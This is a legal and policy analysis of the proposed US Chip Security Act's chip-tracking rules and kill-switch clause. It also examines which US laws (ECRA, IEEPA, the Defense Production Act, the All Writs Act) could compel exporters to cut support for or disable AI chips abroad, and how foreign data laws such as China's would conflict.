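The June amendment would let Commerce verify who owns an exported chip and where it is, "in a manner the Secretary determines appropriate". Commerce could then keep a record of each chip's location and current user.

All the versions contain this power, but the drafters seem to have been unsure what they wanted. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a discussion draft dated 29 August, contains a bracketed question: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" The June text defines the record only in part. It doesn't specify how often Commerce should update it, or whether a location means a country or a particular building.

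The most important change since 2025 is who would have to supply the information. The early versions named only companies with an export licence or other authorisation. The Huizenga amendment of June 2026 would extend the duty to almost everyone who handles a covered chip, including its designer, manufacturer, sellers, distributors, exporters and guards. That would cover small resellers that Nvidia rarely sees and firms that guard data centres, though Commerce might struggle to enforce a demand against a foreign one. A contract manufacturer would not have to build in a security mechanism, but Commerce could still ask it for information.

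The Act would settle much of the doubt over whether BIS can demand a measurement nobody has taken. The new duty would cover whatever information Commerce needs to maintain the record, which must include each chip's location. The required inspections or pings would also create that information. A company that refused would violate ECRA and face the same penalties.

An exporter could still argue that the duty to supply information covers only new shipments and not, say, chips it sold in 2025. That duty applies to people involved with a chip "being exported", while the power to verify locations applies to a chip that "has been exported". If the argument succeeded, BIS would have to use its subpoena power to get information about the older sales.

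The Act would not require Commerce to keep a record of where the chips are. Rehman thinks it should, because the record would help enforcement now and could help verify a treaty on AI later. That seems right if Congress wants to know the chips' locations, because Commerce could otherwise approve each exporter's inspection scheme and never combine the results.

### Deadlines and waivers

If the president signed the June text on 31 December 2026, Commerce would begin assessing possible mechanisms that day and would have to report to Congress by late July 2027. It would publish a proposed rule by late September. The final rule and the requirement to secure exported chips would be due by the end of December 2027.

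Stronger mechanisms might not be required until the end of 2030, because Commerce would have two years from enactment to assess them and up to two more to require them. The May 2025 bill would have obliged Commerce to impose any additional mechanisms it judged appropriate, but the June text only allows it to. Rehman considers the timetable far too slow for the pace of AI and wants Commerce to act well before its deadlines.

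The consultation is unusual for BIS. The June text gives the act ECRA's exemption from normal rulemaking procedures, but separately orders Commerce to publish a proposal and consult the public. Commerce would also have to explain how the rule applies in countries whose laws restrict what data can leave, and be flexible where those laws require a different approach.

Commerce could waive any of the requirements, but only under conditions that are hard to meet together. After consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments, it would have to find that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security. It would also have to find that using "any and all" of its ECRA powers had not dealt with the problem of foreign chips that the rule doesn't cover. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

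The waiver is presumably meant for cases where customers turn to Chinese chips that have no such checks. The May 2025 bill had no waiver. The July draft had one that required only seven days' notice, but Commerce would first have had to try extending US export controls to the competing foreign chips.

### Kill switches and geofencing

A foreign customer might reasonably worry that a tracking law would also bring a way to disable chips remotely. Foster, the lead Democratic sponsor, has separately favoured chips that would not start without a licence, and the May 2025 bill directed Commerce to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which would include disabling them.

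The July 2025 draft removed that study and added a provision that remains in the June amendment. Under that provision, nothing in the act may be construed to "direct the Secretary" to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop or slow down outside a permitted area.

This clause means only that the act doesn't order Commerce to require kill switches. A ban would need wording like "the Secretary may not require", which no published version has. If another statute allowed Commerce to demand a disabling function, perhaps as a condition of an export licence, the clause would leave that power intact. Another item in the same list makes this almost explicit by preserving Commerce's other enforcement powers under ECRA and "any other provision of law". A chip company that objected to such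 a licence condition couldn't rely on the Chip Security Act and would have to show that the other statute didn't authorise it.

Commerce would have a harder time using the act itself to require a kill switch. The definition of a security mechanism opens with language broad enough to include one, and the act would let Commerce require enhanced mechanisms later. But all the listed mechanisms are ways to show that a chip has not been diverted, and a kill switch doesn't show that. A company could also point out that the drafters deleted the study of disabling methods in the same revision that added the reassurance. Commerce might reply that Congress could have prohibited kill switches and chose not to. The company would probably win that argument, though its case would rest on inference.

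The act's hardware clause would not direct Commerce to mandate a location check that requires physical changes to the chip, but it would not forbid such a check. The act also would not stop a chip designer from voluntarily building in a kill switch.

### What it would cost

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's March version would cost $12 million from 2026 to 2031, which Congress would have to appropriate separately. BIS would need the equivalent of 10 more full-time staff, at an average of $240,000 a year each, to write the rules, process licence applications, find unlicensed exporters and prepare reports.

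Ten people could not do much tracking themselves. If Commerce chose to keep the record of chip locations, it would have to rely heavily on reports from companies, including those with a stake in what is reported.

The budget office also found that the duty to supply information would impose a new federal mandate on companies in the chip trade that don't need a licence. Because the companies would have the information readily available, it expected the cost to stay below $214 million a year, the threshold at which the law treats such a mandate as expensive. That assumption is plausible for invoices and delivery addresses but less so for a chip's current location, which Nvidia could not fully establish at Megaspeed's sites even by sending staff.

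This figure excludes the cost of the security mechanisms themselves, such as inspections or software, even if exporters spend heavily on them. No exporter is entitled to a licence, so under the budget rules new conditions for getting one do not count as a mandate.

### Smuggling, security and feasibility

Supporters mainly cite the smuggling cases. In its *Action Alert* (2026), FDD Action, the lobbying arm of a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, urged the House Foreign Affairs Committee to approve the act and said it would bring technical measures to detect and prevent smuggling. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, wanted confidence that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military", according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The Super Micro indictment had come only a week earlier and, as Bloomberg Government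 noted, made the bill more urgent.

Some advocates of the act are careless with numbers. The Washington Examiner editorial *Pass the Chip Security Act* cites a plot to send China 600 Nvidia chips worth $170 million. That is more than $280,000 a chip, which is closer to the price of an eight-chip server. The editorial's larger point, that smugglers go to great lengths to fool inspectors, is well supported.

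One weakness of the act is that the June text would still accept periodic audits as a security mechanism. In the Super Micro case, the conspirators allegedly used replica servers to fool both a company audit and a Commerce Department inspection. Rehman argues that some inspections must be random or at very short notice, because otherwise smugglers can prepare for them. A ping that required the chip to prove its identity would have been much harder to fake with non-working replicas. The act would make that scheme more difficult only if Commerce required such pings or much better inspections.

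Industry's security objection applies more to pings than to inspections. Nvidia has argued since 2025 that building hidden controls into chips would give hackers a way in. Software that only reports a location is less dangerous than a kill switch, but it still adds code and an outside connection that an attacker might exploit. A central record of the world's advanced AI chips would also interest foreign spies. The June text partly addresses these concerns by requiring Commerce to consider new vulnerabilities when it assesses stronger mechanisms and to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks. Commerce could avoid most of the software risk by relying on inspections, but that would make the checks easier to cheat.

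The feasibility objection now looks weaker. Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, according to Eastland. But Nvidia privately told Foster that the act's tracking requirements were technically doable, according to an *MIT Technology Review* report of November 2026 that Newsroom America summarised. Shortly before Huang's hearing, Nvidia then announced that it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to run its Fleet Intelligence tracking software, which can support US government audits. Nvidia would probably not require this of its customers if it still thought tracking couldn't be done. However, tracking chips at a neocloud that agrees to run the software is much easier than tracking those held by a smuggler who is trying to defeat it.

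## US powers to order chips disabled in peace and war

The Chip Security Act would not require anyone to disable a chip, and it would not change any power officials have under other laws to order chips disabled. Officials might use those laws to give an exporter three different kinds of order. The first is to stop supporting a chip, which means withholding repairs, software updates and advice. The second is to use a kill switch that the chip already has. The third is to build a kill switch, probably by writing new software for chips that customers already own.

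Export control law lets the government cut off support for exported chips in peacetime. The government would probably need a declared emergency to order an exporter to use an existing kill switch, unless the exporter had agreed to such orders as a condition of its licence. No statute clearly lets officials make a company build a new kill switch for chips it has already sold.

### What export control law can do after a sale

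ECRA mostly governs the movement of goods, although the U.S. Code's *§ 4812. Authority of the President* also covers what Americans do anywhere in the world to help with certain weapons or with foreign military, security or intelligence services. So if a chip stays in the same Malaysian data centre, with the same owner and user, most of the act's powers don't apply to it until someone tries to ship, sell or service it.

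Licence conditions are the clearest way to compel an exporter to act in peacetime. Section 4813 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code lets BIS attach conditions that bind both American and foreign companies. BIS could license a sale only if the chips had a kill switch and the exporter agreed to use it on instruction. An exporter that later refused would violate its licence, and therefore ECRA. This only works for chips that BIS licenses on those terms.

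A licence condition on disabling chips would be hard to keep secret, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* rules require the exporter to tell other parties in writing about any conditions that apply to them. The conditions also lapse if BIS later relaxes its controls so that the chips no longer need a licence.

The rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) let it revise, suspend or revoke any licence "without notice", and it has explained that it need not wait for a violation (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2011). It can also order the return of a shipment in transit. BIS might argue that its power to revise a licence lets it add a disabling condition after the chips have arrived. The exporter would reply that it had shipped under different terms and had finished using the licence. The exporter seems to have the better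 argument, though no published ruling on the point has been found.

### How is-informed letters work

BIS can immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company, without issuing a new rule, by sending it an is-informed letter. Section 4813 expressly allows BIS to notify people "individually by specific notice" that they need a licence. Under several of its regulations, BIS can give the notice orally if it follows up in writing within two working days.

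An is-informed letter can impose a licence requirement on a product that needed no licence the day before. The company must then stop those exports or apply for a licence, which BIS can refuse or grant with conditions. BIS sent such letters to chip companies in 2022, ahead of its October rule on exports to China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023). BIS also sends milder letters that only warn a company about a customer. Recipients of these generally have to resolve the warning signs, apply for a licence, or do both, depending on the letter, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024). Outside export control, BIS can send similar notices to carmakers and importers under its rules on internet-connected vehicles, according to the eCFR's *§ 791.311 “Is-informed”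 notices*.

An is-informed letter forbids an export without a licence. It cannot order the company to do anything to a chip it has already exported. BIS could use one to stop an exporter sending software updates or spare parts to the Malaysian operator, but the chips would keep running. As the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) describes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, a prohibition worked as a kill switch against Anthropic in June 2026 only because the company's models ran on servers it controlled.

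BIS's ordinary peacetime powers would probably be enough to disable a chip designed to need a new digital permission from its maker every month. BIS could require a licence to send the permission and then refuse to grant one, and the chip would stop working within a month. An order to stop supporting the chip would therefore disable it, without the government having to compel anyone to do anything.

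### Bans on servicing

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Prohibitions* forbid anyone to sell, use, store or "otherwise service" an item while knowing that someone has broken the export rules in connection with it. An exporter that knew 1,500 of its chips had gone illegally to China would therefore have to stop supporting them, even without a letter from the Bureau. A different prohibition covers American companies that support military-intelligence users in China, Russia and several other countries, even if the product falls outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

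BIS can also issue a denial order, which cuts a named company off from American exports. Under the standard terms, no one may service a controlled item that the company owns. In 2022 BIS issued temporary denial orders against Aeroflot and other Russian airlines that flew Boeing aircraft. The airlines lost their legal source of American parts and maintenance but kept flying. A data centre under such an order would probably keep running at least as well for a while, because servers need far less maintenance than airliners.

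The servicing bans could even make it harder to disable a chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Enforcement and Protective Measures* defines servicing under a denial order to include "modification". An exporter that sent disabling software to a denied company's chip would arguably be modifying it, and would want BIS's written permission first. BIS could easily give that permission, but it would not require the exporter to disable the chip.

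BIS's best argument for a direct order rests on two general clauses in section 4813. One lets BIS require "measures for compliance" with export controls, and the other lets it take any further action that is necessary to carry out the act and not otherwise prohibited. Disabling a smuggled chip could plausibly count as a compliance measure, because it stops someone from benefiting from an illegal transfer. The argument is much weaker for a chip that its owner bought lawfully and still keeps in the approved building, because the government would be using catch-all language in an export law to control property after the export was over.

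### Limits on challenging BIS in court

An exporter would have trouble getting a court to review a BIS order. The Administrative Procedure Act normally lets people ask a court to set aside an agency decision that is unlawful, unreasonable or poorly explained, but ECRA's section on administrative procedure exempts nearly all of BIS's functions from that act's review provisions.

The exporter could still argue that the order violated the Constitution or that BIS plainly lacked the power to issue it, but such claims are hard to win. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled against Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that challenged its place on the Entity List in this way. The company would have needed to show that BIS had clearly overstepped a specific limit in the statute.

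An exporter could instead refuse the order and defend itself when BIS tried to punish it. BIS can impose a civil penalty only after a formal hearing, and prosecutors would have to prove a wilful violation to a jury. But an executive who refused would risk prison over the unsettled meaning of "measures for compliance".

### IEEPA and the power to compel

Unlike ECRA, IEEPA explicitly lets the president "direct and compel" dealings in property, as well as prohibit them, after declaring an emergency. A foreign country or national must have an interest in the property. The dealings listed in the U.S. Code's *§ 1702. Presidential authorities* include using the property and "exercising any right, power, or privilege with respect to" it.

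IEEPA lets the president direct how an exporter subject to US jurisdiction exercises any power it has with respect to foreign-owned property. Like the act's reporting power, this covers a foreign company's chip after the sale. If the exporter can switch the chip off remotely, it has a power with respect to that chip, and the president can direct it to use that power. An exporter might object that Congress was thinking of ownership rights and bank accounts when it passed the act in 1977. That is a reasonable point, but the act's wording is broad enough to support the government's reading.

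The best precedent for compulsion is the settlement of the Iranian hostage crisis, in which Presidents Carter and Reagan ordered American banks to transfer frozen Iranian assets. The Supreme Court upheld the orders in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), relying on IEEPA for the transfers. Banks transfer assets every day, however. Ordering an exporter to use an existing kill switch would be fairly similar, but ordering it to design one would not, and the exporter could argue that it has no "power" over the chip to exercise until the switch exists.

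IEEPA has exceptions for personal communications and for information such as publications and films. Federal judges relied on these exceptions in 2020 to block orders against TikTok. A chip is neither, but the exceptions also bar indirect regulation, so an operator whose chips ran a news site or a messaging service could argue that they prohibit an order to disable those chips. ECRA incorporates the same exceptions.

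Besides declaring an emergency, the president must consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance" and report to it immediately. These requirements do not slow a president down much. Congress can end an emergency only with the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### Confiscation and declared war

When the United States "is engaged in armed hostilities" or has been attacked, IEEPA also lets the president confiscate the property of foreign people, organisations or countries that he determines took part in the hostilities or attack, or helped. The government then owns the property and can do what it likes with it. In March 2003, President George W. Bush found that the United States and Iraq were engaged in armed hostilities and confiscated Iraqi government funds held in American accounts.

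Confiscation does little to help the government disable chips. It applies only to property subject to US jurisdiction, which covers a server in California for repair but probably not one in Tehran. Even if the government owned a chip, it would still need the exporter's help to disable it remotely.

IEEPA grew out of the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. The older act lists almost the same powers, including the power to "direct and compel", and lets the government take title to any foreign national's property, even if the owner had no connection to the war. Between 1945 and the early 1970s, presidents also used it in peacetime to freeze assets and restrict exports, according to the Congressional Research Service. After finding that the country had been in a state of emergency for more than 40 years, Congress passed IEEPA to limit peacetime use. New measures under the older act now require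 war, which Congress has not declared since 1942. An exporter that could resist a disabling order under IEEPA would have much the same arguments against one under the Trading with the Enemy Act, because the relevant wording is so similar.

### The Defense Production Act

The DPA's powers to direct industry are in Title I, separate from the information power in section 705. They let the president require a company to put defence contracts ahead of its other work, to accept contracts it would rather refuse, and to follow the government's instructions on allocating "materials, services, and facilities". He can use them without a war or emergency, as long as he considers the order necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence.

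To get chips disabled, the Defense Department might try placing a priority order under the Defense Production Act for a service, such as switching off 8,000 chips in Malaysia. Although the chips would be outside the act's territory, the exporter's engineers and servers would be within it. Whether the exporter had to accept the order would depend largely on whether it already provided such a service. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, written after the Pentagon threatened that company with the act, points to a regulation that lets companies reject orders for "a service not performed" unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

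Some federal agencies have said that the Defense Production Act lets them make a company accept a contract for a product it doesn't ordinarily make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, argues that Congress would have had to grant that power clearly. On his reading, the act would not support an order to build a kill switch, but it might support an order to use one that the company already operates.

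The allocation power is vaguer. It lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary, which could plausibly cover an order to withhold updates from foreign customers. An order to disable a customer's chip is harder to describe as allocation. Presidents have rarely used this power since the Korean War, so there are few court rulings on it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested reserving it for an emergency such as a conflict or another country's decisive breakthrough in AI. Title I would lapse if Congress let the act expire.

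### Closing networks and seizing plants

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is sometimes called a presidential kill switch for the internet. If the president proclaims a state or threat of war involving the United States, he may close any "facility or station for wire communication" in the country or let a government department take it over. The president has broader emergency powers over radio stations.

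The definition of wire communication arguably covers a server that an exporter uses to send updates to its chips. If so, the government could close the server under Section 706, which would stop any chips that need regular permission from it to run. The government could also take control of the server and try to send a disabling command itself, but it would still need the exporter's cryptographic keys and probably some of its engineers. Section 706 covers facilities and equipment, and does not clearly oblige a company's staff to help. No president has publicly used it on anything resembling a chip maker's update service.

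The plant-seizure statute, 50 U.S.C. § 3816, is a poorer fit for an order to disable chips. It lets the president place compulsory orders, in peacetime as well as war, for goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy programme. If a company refuses, the president can seize its plant and run it, and the people responsible can face up to three years in prison. But the statute concerns the production of "articles or materials", and disabling an existing chip produces neither, so the Pentagon could not use it for that purpose, though it might use it to obtain new chips.

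### The All Writs Act and the iPhone

A federal court can sometimes order a company to help the government even if no statute describes the help. The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to carry out their existing powers. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court relied on the Act to uphold an order requiring a phone company to help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. The Court noted that the company was closely connected to the matter, that the burden was small, and that the company already used the same kind of recording device for its own purposes.

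In February 2016 the government went further and obtained an order from a magistrate judge in California requiring Apple to write software that would remove security features from an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino. Apple refused, objecting that the FBI was asking it to create something that did not exist. It estimated that the job would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. That same month a judge in Brooklyn sided with Apple in a drug case about another iPhone, finding, as Rozenshtein recounts, that the government wanted authority "that Congress chose not to confer". The FBI then got into the San Bernardino phone with outside help and dropped its request, so no appeals court decided the question.

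Prosecutors could try something similar with smuggled chips. They might ask a court to forfeit the chips to the government, which is sometimes possible even with property abroad, and then to order the exporter to disable them so the smugglers could not keep using them. *New York Telephone* would support the request if the exporter already had a kill switch, but the Brooklyn ruling would help the exporter if it had to write one. Either way, the court could issue the order only as part of a case, so this approach suits a smuggling prosecution much better than a war, in which the government might want to disable thousands of lawfully purchased chips within hours.

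| Power | Trigger | Reach over a chip already sold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECRA | None beyond export control purposes | Can cut off support; can require disabling if the licence did | Mostly forbids rather than compels |
| IEEPA directions | Declared emergency over a foreign threat | Foreign-owned chips anywhere, through a US exporter | No precedent for disabling products |
| IEEPA confiscation | Armed hostilities or an attack | Property of those involved, within US jurisdiction | Misses most chips abroad |
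| Trading with the Enemy Act | Declared war | Much like IEEPA directions | No declaration since 1942 |
| DPA Title I | President's national defence finding | The exporter's services in the US, not the chip itself | Unclear whether it covers services a company doesn't offer |
| Communications Act, section 706 | Proclaimed state or threat of war, for wire facilities | Only through servers and networks in the US | Doesn't clearly compel staff to act |
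| 50 U.S.C. § 3816 | President's national security finding | None | Concerns production of military goods |
| All Writs Act | A court case | Chips connected with the case | Slow, and doubtful for new software |

### What the 2026 hostilities with Iran changed

The fighting between the United States and Iran in 2026 met some of these conditions, but it gave the president little new power over chips.

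The president did not need the fighting to use IEEPA against Iran, because the emergency that President Carter declared in 1979 is still in force. However, IEEPA requires a new declaration for a new threat. The 1979 emergency could support an order to disable Iranian companies' chips, but not an order to disable chips in Malaysia that were serving the Chinese army. For that, the president might find a suitable emergency among the dozens in force under IEEPA, and he could otherwise declare another.

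The fighting met the "armed hostilities" condition for confiscation while it lasted. Bush's finding on Iraq shows that the condition doesn't require a declaration of war. Because it is written in the present tense, a lasting ceasefire would make a new confiscation harder to defend, although the president could rely on the separate clause about a country that "has been attacked". The practical effect on chips would be small in any case, because Iran was already under a comprehensive US embargo and any chips smuggled there would be outside US jurisdiction.

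The hostilities did not make the Trading with the Enemy Act's wartime powers available, because Congress did not declare war. They could have supported a proclamation of war or threatened war under section 706 of the Communications Act, but that section requires the proclamation itself, and none has come to light. The Export Control Reform Act, Title I of the Defense Production Act, the plant-seizure statute and the All Writs Act do not depend on hostilities.

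Much the same rules would apply in a conflict with China over Taiwan. The president could use IEEPA before any fighting and confiscate Chinese property in the United States once fighting began. The Trading with the Enemy Act would apply only if Congress declared war.

### Presidential power and the tariff ruling

If the president found all these statutes too narrow and relied on his own authority as commander in chief, the main obstacle would be *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman had seized most of the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no power to do so. One of the laws he had not used was the plant-seizure section of the Selective Service Act, now 50 U.S.C. § 3816, whose conditions the government admitted it had not met.

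Courts now use the test from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. The president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised his action, weaker when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its wishes. An order to stop supporting a diverted chip easily passes this test, because ECRA authorises it. An order to use an existing kill switch would be in the strongest category if IEEPA covers it. An order to build a kill switch would probably have to rely on Congress's silence, which would put it in the middle category. The Chip Security Act's kill-switch clause wouldn't count as opposition from Congress, because it only clarifies that the act itself doesn't require a kill switch.

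As commander in chief, the president has much more freedom on a battlefield than over private companies at home. He could order the military to bomb an enemy's data centre or hack its chips without using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Forcing a company in California to disable the chips is closer to President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War, which the Supreme Court ruled unconstitutional in 1952.

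In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court struck down, by six votes to three, the tariffs that President Trump had imposed on nearly every country under IEEPA. He had relied on the act's power to "regulate" importation. The Court held that taxing imports is different in kind from the powers IEEPA lists, and noted that no earlier president had found a tariff power in the act.

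A disabling order would be easier to defend than the tariffs were. "Compel" is one of the nine listed verbs, and the Court treated each as authorising a distinct action. The order also raises no tax, and taxation was central to the ruling. An exporter challenging the order would rely on the part of the opinion that only Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined. They would require clear authorisation from Congress for powers of great economic and political significance, even in emergencies. They were less definite about an exception for foreign affairs, which they rejected for tariffs in particular.

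The size of an order would therefore matter. Switching off one suspected smuggler's chips resembles an ordinary sanction, but switching off every American AI chip in Asia could cripple banks, hospitals and allied governments, and the three justices might well ask where Congress had clearly authorised that. They would be even more sceptical if the president claimed that the word "compel" let him direct what companies design.

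A court might also rule too late to help a chip operator. Lower courts found the tariffs unlawful but paused their own rulings, so the tariffs stayed in effect until the Supreme Court decided (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Importers can at least seek refunds, but an operator whose chips were disabled for the first three months of a war could not recover the lost computing time.

### Whether code is speech

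Apple argued in 2016 that a government order to write software would violate the First Amendment, because code is speech and the government can't make people say things they don't believe. No court ruled on that argument in Apple's case. Federal appeals courts have held that computer code can be protected speech, but they give the government more room to regulate what code does than what it expresses.

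An exporter ordered only to stop sending updates would have a weak objection on this ground, at least if the order concerned the customer and not any message in the software. Sending an existing disabling command is also mostly functional, like turning a valve. The objection is stronger if engineers must write new code that they think is dangerous and add the company's digital signature, which the chip uses to check that the code is genuine. Even then, a judge might decide that the code expresses nothing beyond an instruction to stop.

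Rozenshtein thinks that forcing an AI company to retrain a model raises unsettled First Amendment questions, because the training may reflect the company's values. Chip firmware is less recognisable as opinion. The speech argument could help an exporter resist an order to build a kill switch, but it probably wouldn't be enough unless the government's statutory authority for the order were also weak.

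### Paying the owner

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. This requirement would rarely prevent a disabling order, because the owner's usual remedy is to sue for money afterwards, while the chips stay off.

If an eight-chip server costs about $280,000, the hypothetical Malaysian operator's 1,000 servers would be worth around $280 million, and the operator would struggle to recover that sum. Freezing property under a sanctions programme is generally not a taking that requires compensation, because the owner keeps title and may get the use back. Permanently destroying the chips would look more like a taking. However, the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution, and a foreign company can sue in the federal claims court only if its own country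 lets Americans bring similar claims.

Even an American owner might lose a claim for compensation if the government disabled its chips in wartime. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court held that the government owed oil companies nothing for depots in Manila that the army had destroyed to keep them from the advancing Japanese. The government would cite that case if it disabled an American cloud company's chips as an enemy approached the data center. The case would be less persuasive if the chips were in Malaysia and the enemy was renting them over the internet.

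An exporter ordered to withhold support or use an existing kill switch would have little claim to compensation. It no longer owns the chips, and the Supreme Court has long held that the government need not pay for business a company loses because of a lawful wartime order. An exporter that had to spend months engineering a new kill switch could make a stronger claim, and the government might simply offer payment.

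### Who protects the exporter from lawsuits

A company that disables a customer's chips can expect the customer to sue. It might also be committing a crime, because the main US computer-crime law forbids intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation, and can apply to machines abroad that affect American commerce. A contract might authorise the exporter to disable a chip, but an informal call from a Commerce official might not.

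IEEPA gives strong protection to companies that comply with orders issued under it. Compliance is a "full acquittance and discharge" of the company's obligations to the extent of the order, and no court may hold anyone liable for acting in good faith under the act. If the Malaysian operator sued the exporter in California for breach of contract, the exporter could rely on these provisions to have the case dismissed.

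The DPA similarly protects companies from liability for complying with an order, even if a court later declares the order invalid. This protection remains in force after the act expires. The Supreme Court held in a 1996 case about the makers of Agent Orange, a herbicide used in the Vietnam War, that the provision gives companies a defence but does not oblige the government to reimburse them if they have to pay anyway.

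The sections of ECRA that give BIS its licensing powers contain no such protection from liability. An exporter might therefore prefer a formal IEEPA order to a request from BIS, even if it was willing to disable the chips. The order would protect it in American courts, but a Malaysian court, for example, would have no duty to honour it.

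## Foreign laws that forbid compliance or impose rival orders

The chips, the customer and some of an exporter's staff may be in a country that forbids what a US order requires. American judges have faced this conflict for decades in disputes over records, and they usually make the company hand the records over. They have much less experience with orders to disable a machine in a country where doing so may be a crime.

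### Records held abroad

A US court with jurisdiction over a company can order it to produce records from any country if the company has "possession, custody, or control" of them. Disputes are mostly about control, because multinationals keep many records in subsidiaries. The federal appeals court that covers California asks whether the company has a legal right to obtain the records. Some other courts require only a practical ability to get them. A parent that owns all of a foreign subsidiary will usually meet either test.

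An exporter doesn't control the files of an independent distributor in Singapore unless their contract gives the exporter a right to them. So an exporter that adds audit rights to its contracts to satisfy BIS may also widen what BIS can subpoena.

The best-known cases concern the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank with an office in Miami. In 1982 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a contempt order against the bank for withholding records from a grand jury. According to the court's 1984 opinion, prosecutors served another subpoena in Miami in March 1983 for records in the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Antigua. The bank resisted again, and a fine of $25,000 a day grew to $1,825,000. The trial judge had found that the bank did not act in good faith.

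*Obtaining Records from a Foreign Bank*, a note in a European law journal, says prosecutors can serve a subpoena on any US branch of a foreign bank to get records that the parent bank keeps at home. The Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 279. Subpoenas* calls these "Bank of Nova Scotia subpoenas" and notes that courts uphold them even if compliance would break a foreign secrecy law. A Taiwanese server builder with a sales office in Texas would be similarly exposed.

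American judges consider foreign law under a principle called comity, which means respect for other countries' laws and interests. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), two French manufacturers sued over a plane crash in Iowa objected that French law barred them from giving evidence. The Supreme Court held that such a law does not remove an American court's power to order a company to produce evidence. It told judges to consider how important and specific the request is, whether the information originated in the United States, whether it can be obtained another way, and which country's interests would suffer more. Courts also consider the hardship to the company and whether it has acted in good faith.

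### The Chinese banks

In 2019 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., applied these factors to three Chinese banks. Prosecutors wanted records from 2012 to 2017 on a Chinese company that they believed was a front for North Korea. The government admitted that the banks would break Chinese law by complying. The court still upheld contempt orders that fined each bank $50,000 a day, though the trial judge had suspended the fines during the appeal.

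The judges gave national security the most weight. The banks had proposed that prosecutors use the two countries' legal assistance agreement instead, but the US government had sent China 50 requests for bank records over a decade and received nothing in response to 35. The judges still called the decision hard. In 1987 the same court had refused to punish a bank in a rather similar position, but that case did not involve national security.

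A case about AI chips diverted to the Chinese military would resemble the North Korean one. The exporter's best new argument would be hardship. In 2019, the trial judge in the North Korean case found no example of a Chinese state-owned company suffering severe consequences for obeying a foreign court, and treated the threatened penalties as speculative. China has since adopted stronger penalties and begun using some of its newer rules, so a judge today could not dismiss the danger as easily. The hardship argument probably still wouldn't change the result if the records were essential and the government made a credible national security case.

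The banking case is of limited use against foreign data centres. One of the three banks had no US branch, and the government reached it through a statute that covers foreign banks with accounts at American banks. No similar statute covers data centres.

### China's limits on handing over data

China's Data Security Law is the most direct obstacle to a US demand for location data. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2021) of the law, "data" means any information record, electronic or otherwise, so a chip's serial number and address qualify. Article 36 forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement institutions without official approval. Chinese officials would probably consider BIS a law enforcement institution because it has its own enforcement agents.

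Suppose an exporter has lawfully sold chips to a data centre in Shanghai, and its Chinese subsidiary logs the chips' location readings there. If the subsidiary sent the log to BIS without Chinese government approval, it would risk a fine of up to 1 million yuan, or 5 million yuan (about $700,000) if the consequences were serious. Responsible managers could be fined up to 500,000 yuan, and officials could suspend the business or revoke its permits.

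The subsidiary might instead send the log to its American parent, which could then answer the subpoena. *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021), by the law firm Jones Day, says that the article, read cautiously, covers any data in China that a company gives directly to foreign authorities, but that it is less clear whether it covers a transfer to a private party in foreign litigation. A transfer to a parent company raises a similar doubt, and would look especially suspicious if it happened the day after the subpoena arrived.

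The outcome may be different if the chips report directly to California. Global Law Office (2021) observed that the final text of article 36 applies to organisations and individuals in China, whereas earlier drafts did not specify a location. The exporter and the log would both be in California, so the article would not seem to stop the exporter from answering BIS. But China has separate controls on sending "important data" abroad, and a list of where a major Chinese company keeps its AI chips might come under them. The data centre could also block the connection.

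Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law contains a similar ban for information about identifiable people. A chip's location is not usually personal, but the log might name the technician who installed it. Removing names before sending anything is an obvious precaution, because serious violations can cost a company up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of its annual turnover. A 2018 law on judicial assistance also forbids people and organisations in China from supplying evidence abroad for criminal investigations unless they have approval.

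### Chinese countermeasures and the 2026 decrees

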